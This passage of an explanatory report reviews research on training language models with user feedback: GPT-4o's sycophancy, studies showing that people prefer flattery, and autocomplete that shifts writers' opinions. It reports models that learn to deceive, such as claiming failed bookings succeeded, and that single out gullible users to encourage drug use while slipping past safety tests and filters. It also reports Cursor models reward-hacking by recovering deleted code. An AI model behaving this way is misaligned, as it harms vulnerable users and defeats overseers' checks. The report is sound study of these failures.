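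In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that each change "may have played a part" in the sycophancy and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company shapes its models. The thumbs reward is a plausible contributor, but OpenAI has published no experiment that removes it and keeps the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it mattered.

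OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Blocking a release on the judgment of a few testers is a change of policy, because it sometimes means going against a favourable A/B test.

### Where sycophancy starts

Recent evidence suggests that much of the sycophancy usually blamed on preference training is present before that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. It measured how often a model agreed with a user's opinions, validated users who asked for personal advice, and abandoned a correct answer when a user objected.

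Models that had only learned to imitate example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, Tülu 3, it raised agreement with users' opinions from 85% to 92% but lowered the rate of abandoning correct answers from 51% to 45%. These models learned from fixed, published data sets, so the study doesn't test what happens when a company adds a reward based on its own users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It does suggest that removing such a reward would still leave a good deal of sycophancy.

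Another difficulty is that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account by grading each user's claim as well as the answer. They examined three sets of human preferences and calculated how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one:

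| Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers playing the user (HH-RLHF) | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Users of a public comparison site (Chatbot Arena) | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But in Chatbot Arena, the dataset that matters most for user feedback, people who brought their own questions clearly preferred agreement even when their moral or personal claims were wrong. Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred disagreement in such cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking the balance of these cases before training, so that the data don't reward agreement where people need correcting.

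They also found that placing a description of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. This is relevant to OpenAI's remark that memory had sometimes made sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Whether users want it

Training on thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery because people tend to like it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 people, in which participants rated sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality. In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Those who got endorsement were more willing to use the chatbot again. They also became 25% more convinced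 that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, effects that a thumbs-up does not record.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Most (54.6%) wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, largely because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. A separate three-week study compared people who used a sycophantic chatbot with people who used a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral one's users (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), a difference that ratings of single answers could not have revealed.

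Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 1,500 people decisions on topics such as money and public policy, and recorded which way each person initially leaned. A standard chatbot offered 63% more arguments for that side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they had chatted than if they had not. When the researchers told the chatbot to be even more sycophantic, participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

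These results are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that was already sycophantic with one that was more so. People may like a moderate amount of agreement, particularly about their own conflicts, and find too much of it unhelpful. If so, user feedback could hold sycophancy at a level that is pleasant but still harmful, though it would not push a model towards endless flattery.

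### Learning whom to manipulate

An average preference hides differences between people, and a model can learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users in four settings:

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
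| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | Hearing nothing about the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The training loop resembles one a company could run with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users. The current model talks to a second language model, which plays the user and rates its answers. Conversations with especially good ratings become desirable examples for KTO, the method for unpaired labels, and those with especially bad ratings become undesirable examples. The newly trained model then has new conversations, and the process repeats until the ratings stop rising.

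The researchers started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. Random variation in the model's answers was enough to start it, because slightly more indulgent answers earned better ratings. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

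In the therapy setting, it is implausible that every user would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers made only some users exploitable, meaning that they would give good ratings to harmful answers. The opening description hinted at each user's character, for example that someone was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

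A small calculation shows why the other 98% offer so little protection. Suppose exploitable users reward only encouragement, and the others reward only good advice:

| Policy | Average reward with 2% exploitable users |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.02 |
| Encouragement for exploitable users only | 1.00 |

The third policy gets the best ratings, and most users don't rate it down because they never see the harmful answers. Such a policy is also hard to detect. A developer looking at average ratings would see a 2-point improvement, and a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two harmful ones. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model trained with 2% exploitable users and the original model. The tests often failed to detect the problem even in models trained only with exploitable users.

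### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to every round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the models' scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that this had worked.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried filters based on a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.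 The filter missed this manipulation because it is harder to recognize.

Like Cursor's original treatment of broken tool calls, filtering removes an example without penalizing the behaviour. Cursor solved its problem by using the discarded examples as negative ones. A similar attempt here was less successful, probably because software can reliably identify an invalid tool call, while a judge has to decide whether advice is manipulative. The filter removed many conversations in the therapy and political settings, but the models still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones it let through.

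A model's written reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The text sometimes contained open plans to manipulate the user, supposedly for their own benefit, but it doesn't necessarily reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

### The objection that the users were simulated

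All the feedback in these experiments came from simulated users. The researchers wrote instructions that made these users reward harmful answers, so it is not surprising that a model trained on those rewards gave such answers. They also concede that the setting with risky actions is unrealistic, because the harmful choice always had a pleasant outcome for the user.

Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of users give exploitable feedback, which is much easier to believe than that most do. They also cite a study of real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which RLHF made models better at convincing annotators that wrong answers were right. Repeating the Williams experiment with real users would be expensive and, in a setting such as drug use, hard to justify ethically.

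The reply is persuasive about the number of users involved. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, so 2% would be 10 million people. If only 1–3% of them rated an answer, 100,000 to 300,000 people would still be giving ratings that could teach a model to target them.

In the simulation, exploitable users consistently rewarded harmful answers, and their descriptions set them apart. The model could learn to target them without being told that they were gullible, but real users might differ in less obvious ways and react less predictably. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation and that common safeguards can miss it, but they can't show how often this would happen in a real product.

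### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating when real users provide the feedback. In simulated training, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there may be nothing to reveal the problem. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done, so each attempted hack becomes, in effect, a bug report. They add that this holds only if the reward truly captures what users want.

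Users' displeasure corrects a model best when a failure is obvious and unwelcome, as a broken tool call usually is. Even then, it could not correct Composer while Cursor was discarding the relevant examples. The engineers found the unnecessary questions through their own monitoring.

Monitoring can catch cheating in simulated training too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training in which engineers deleted features from working programs and had the model rebuild them. The model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Monitoring software helped the engineers find both. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an earlier model that began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments. The engineers also noticed this during simulated training and countered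 it with extra rewards. Real users would be poor at catching some of these tricks, because someone who needs a missing interface might be pleased that the model could reconstruct it.

The argument is weaker when users can't see the failure. A traveller who is told that a booking succeeded may give a good rating immediately, then find out days later at the airport that it failed. By then, the model may already have been trained on the rating. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a complete result. That should help with code that visibly fails, but a longer task also has more steps that the user may not check.

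Users can't help detect harmful behaviour if they like it. In the therapy setting, the exploitable users could read all of the advice, and they rewarded it. The GPT-4o update is a mixed case. The small group in the A/B test liked the model, but after OpenAI released it to everyone, early usage and other signals, including user feedback, helped the company recognize the problem within three days.

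### Gaming paid annotators

Models can also game paid annotators. Like users, annotators may miss errors or prefer a confident answer to a correct one, as in the study by Wen and colleagues. A reward model trained on their choices also has errors that a language model can exploit. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure of version 12 of Meta's social chatbot to this kind of exploitation.

But a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages reveal a lot about that user, and a chatbot with memory may know much more. Williams and colleagues therefore expect user feedback to be easier to game than annotator feedback. They note an exception for annotators who hold their own conversations with the model, since their messages can also reveal who they are.

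Annotators also have less personal interest in the answer. Someone judging advice about a stranger's quarrel gains nothing from hearing that the stranger was right. A developer can tell annotators what to look for, give them time to check facts and replace those who do poor work, none of which is practical with users. The difference between the crowdworkers and the Community Alignment annotators suggests that the choice of people and the instructions they get may matter as much as whether they are paid.

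## When suggestions change what people write

A model can game its reward by exploiting what users like. A more basic problem remains even when the reward is accurate, because every method so far treats an accepted suggestion as evidence of what the writer wanted. This assumes the writer already wanted to say it before seeing the suggestion. Keyboard makers have long assumed the same. Arnold points out that researchers almost always test text entry by giving people a sentence to copy, so the tests can't show whether suggestions change what people choose to say.

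Real writers often decide what they want to say as they write. If a suggestion helps shape the intention it is supposed to serve, the log partly records the system's influence.

### How a keyboard can create a preference

Suppose 1,000 people regularly review restaurants and end each review with one remark, about either the service or the prices. Without suggestions, half would choose each. A keyboard then suggests one of the two remarks. Writers who had planned that remark accept the suggestion, and 20% of those who had planned the other one switch. Half of those who switch make the new remark a habit.

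The keyboard starts by suggesting service 80% of the time, because its training text happened to mention service more. After each round, the engineers compare the two remarks' acceptance rates and halve how often the keyboard shows the one with the lower rate. If the rates are equal, they change nothing.

| Round | Writers planning to mention service | Keyboard suggests service | Acceptance rate, service | Acceptance rate, prices |
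|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 53% | 80% | 62% | 58% |
| 3 | 56% | 90% | 65% | 55% |
| 4 | 59% | 95% | 67% | 53% |
| 5 | 63% | 98% | 70% | 50% |

The engineers' analysis is statistically sound. In round 1 the keyboard collects 480 acceptances for "service" and 120 for "prices", but they compare acceptance rates, which are equal. By round 5 writers do accept "service" more often. Importance weights can't remove this difference, because the writers have changed. If the keyboard had started by favouring "prices", the table would show a growing preference for "prices".

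The loop depends on people keeping the new habit after they switch. If everyone who switched went back to their original plan for the next review, the acceptance rates would stay at 60% and the engineers would never change anything. Service would still appear in 56% of the finished reviews, and a model trained on those reviews would inherit some of the slant. If that model suggested each remark as often as it appeared in the reviews, the share mentioning service would fall to 51%, so a loop can also fade. A model that always suggested the more common remark would raise the share to 60% and keep it there.

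How much this matters in practice depends on whether suggestions change what people write, whether the change lasts, and whether training on which suggestions people accept strengthens it. Most of the evidence is about the first question.

### Captions with fewer surprises

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to write captions for 12 photographs each. For four captions the keyboard always suggested three words, for four it did so only when the model was confident, and for four it suggested nothing. They called a word predictable if it would have been among the keyboard's three suggestions before the writer typed the word's first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions.

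| Suggestions | Predictable words | Unpredictable words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.9 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
| Only when confident | 7.5 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| Always | 8.3 | 5.6 | 13.9 |

With constant suggestions, writers used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption (1.14, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60). Some probably wrote "man" where they would otherwise have written "hitter" or "baseball player".

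Saving effort doesn't fully explain this, because the captions that took the most typing were also the longest. Arnold and colleagues suspect that suggestions also lead people to skip words. Someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis", tap it, and leave out the colour. The researchers found at least one place where this could have happened in 69% of the captions written without suggestions. They thought of this explanation only after seeing the data, so it needs its own test. If it is right, the log would record that the writer accepted "tennis" but not that the suggestion led them to leave out "green".

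Longer suggestions seem to have a stronger effect. In his dissertation, Arnold reports that phrases made writing even more predictable than single words did.

### Reviews with more praise

A suggestion can also change the meaning of a text. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos first tested whether an ordinary phrase keyboard favours positive phrases. They trained one on equal numbers of Yelp reviews at each star rating. Raters still judged the phrase it suggested at the start of a sentence more positive than what the reviewer had written in 164 of 263 cases. Its single-word suggestions showed no clear bias.

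The researchers then built two versions of the keyboard. Each generated 400 candidate phrases. Among those that were reasonably likely, one version favoured the more positive phrases and the other the more negative. Thirty-eight people wrote four reviews each, two with each version. On a scale from 0 to 2, their sentences averaged 1.22 for positive content with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one. This difference was about three-quarters of the difference associated with one extra star.

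The amount of criticism didn't change significantly, perhaps because even the "negative" keyboard's suggestions were slightly positive on average. The star ratings that people gave after writing didn't change significantly either, so the study found an effect on the text but no evidence of one on opinions.

People also made more favourable comments about the positive keyboard's suggestions. A company that chose between the two keyboards by asking its users would probably have picked the one that distorted their reviews more.

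### Opinions that move with the text

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) tested directly whether an assistant's suggestions affect writers' opinions. The researchers had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, and the other two had an assistant based on GPT-3 that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side. Its suggestions appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused.

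People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in any given sentence as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 in the other direction. These effects are small by the usual standards, but they came from a single session of about six minutes.

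Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts, which was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds but still clear among those who took four to six minutes. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

A larger study has since found the same pattern on other topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people in all. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, those who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Warning people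 about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

The shift also appeared in people who saw the suggestions and used none of them. An acceptance log would miss this influence entirely.

Both studies used assistants designed to take sides. An ordinary assistant would usually have a weaker and less consistent slant, but people use ordinary assistants every day. The loop in the restaurant example depends on how long the shift lasts, which Jakesch and colleagues leave open.

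### Agreeing instead of deciding

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with a similarly slanted assistant, then played back a recording of each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking. Many had begun to ask themselves whether they agreed with the suggested sentence instead of what they thought about the topic.

One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong", a much easier test to pass than matching what the participant had meant to say. Another disliked the assistant's cheerful claims and spent the essay arguing against them, so even the rejected suggestions determined what the essay was about. Two people came to trust the assistant enough to press the tab key without reading to the end of the sentence,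 so their later acceptances are weak evidence of whether the later suggestions were good.

The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or addiction, multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. If a topic would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, this would raise its share to about 50%. In the text that people typed themselves, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65, which would raise a 20% share to 29%.

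These figures probably overstate the effect, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun. Someone who started on loneliness would see more suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis is not strictly causal. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence, because the researchers in 2023 assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected.

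### Different people, similar text

When many people use the same model, their writing can become more alike. In the 2023 sessions, essays written with either assistant covered a narrower range of topics than those written alone. This is weak evidence about ordinary products, because each assistant had instructions to argue one side.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested a model without such instructions. They asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics from their own cultures, with and without its suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians.

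Training on acceptances could either reduce or worsen this. Indian users who rejected Western phrases would teach the model to offer them fewer, provided the company trained a separate model for them or gave the model information about the writer. In a single shared model, the largest or most active group of users would have the most influence. And if people accept any suggestion that is good enough, their acceptances would not show what they might have written instead.

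### The untested half of the loop

These experiments show that suggestions influence people's writing and opinions. They didn't test whether training on accepted suggestions strengthens that influence, because none of them retrained a model on its writers' acceptances and then gave those writers the new version. The 2017 phrase-suggestion study did fit a model to acceptances, but no writer used that model.

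*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models* predicts that text written with slanted models will enter future training data and make later models more slanted. Arnold gives a similar warning. Both describe an effect that passes through finished text, so it could occur even at a company that never records users' taps.

An experiment on judging faces comes closer to testing a feedback loop. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The study found that interacting with the AI increased people's own bias. This supports the idea that a model can influence the people who use it, but judging faces is very different from choosing words,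 and the participants' choices did not then serve as rewards for the AI.

Some of the evidence points against a runaway loop. In the 2023 experiment, people accepted more suggestions when the assistant shared their view. A model trained on those acceptances would therefore tend to move towards what its users already believed and away from an unpopular slant. If each user had a separate model, this training might strengthen each user's existing opinions instead of giving everyone the same ones.

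A company could also use acceptance data to steer its users on purpose. Arnold retells the 2017 study in a chapter called "Learning to Manipulate Content". A platform that wants more polite or enthusiastic comments gains little from suggestions that writers dismiss as irrelevant. With a model of what people accept, it can choose suggestions that push writers in that direction and still get used.

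### Ideas that writers welcome

People sometimes welcome influence on their writing. They ask friends and editors for ideas, and few would say that a good idea made the text less their own. If writers work out what they want to say while writing, a suggestion may not replace anything they had already decided to say.

Participants in these studies often took this view. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, detail and speed, the caption writers chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times, the one with occasional suggestions 101 times and the one without suggestions 20 times. They also left fewer typing errors when they had suggestions. One person whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions, and was glad of the prompt. Most interviewees felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion.

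That feeling is poor evidence, though, because people in the opinion experiments also felt uninfluenced while their views changed. Writers had no control over which ideas the assistant left out, even though they could choose among the ones it showed them.

Some designs might still give writers ideas but put less pressure on them. Arnold proposes that keyboards let users hide whole-word suggestions until they have typed a word's first letter, by which time they probably have a word in mind. This would add at most one tap per word. Arnold also tested questions as prompts, which give writers no text to insert. Thirty people writing encyclopedia-style articles saw either sentences from good articles on similar subjects or questions that those sentences answered, and they clearly preferred the questions. Bhat and colleagues would show suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction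 is clear, and put new ideas in a sidebar.

### Telling help from steering

An acceptance rate can't distinguish a welcome idea from a successful push, since both end in a tap. Other measurements could:

| Measurement | Result if suggestions help | Result if they steer |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions after using assistants with opposite slants | Similar in both groups | Each group moves towards its assistant |
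| Points the writer planned to make | Still there, perhaps with additions | Replaced by the assistant's points |
| Writer's opinion of the text weeks later, after learning of any slant | Stands by it | Would change it |
| Range of topics and styles across writers | As wide as without suggestions | Narrower |

The opinion experiments in effect made the first measurement, and the result looks like steering. New information could also change people's opinions, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that it did not fully explain the shift. The second measurement is harder because stating a plan may commit people to it, which is why the 2023 study avoided asking for opinions beforehand. Researchers could ask only a random half of the writers for their plans, then check whether asking changed what they wrote.

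To compare the range of topics and styles, researchers need some people to write without suggestions. A company that runs A/B tests could easily arrange this, although it would have to get the writers' consent and compare their texts as well as their clicks.

A company could test the loop by starting two copies of a model with opposite slants, giving each to a random group of users, and retraining each copy for several rounds on the suggestions its own group accepted. If the copies became more alike, the users' existing wishes would be guiding the training. If they moved further apart, as the two versions of the restaurant keyboard would, the models would be learning preferences they had helped to create.
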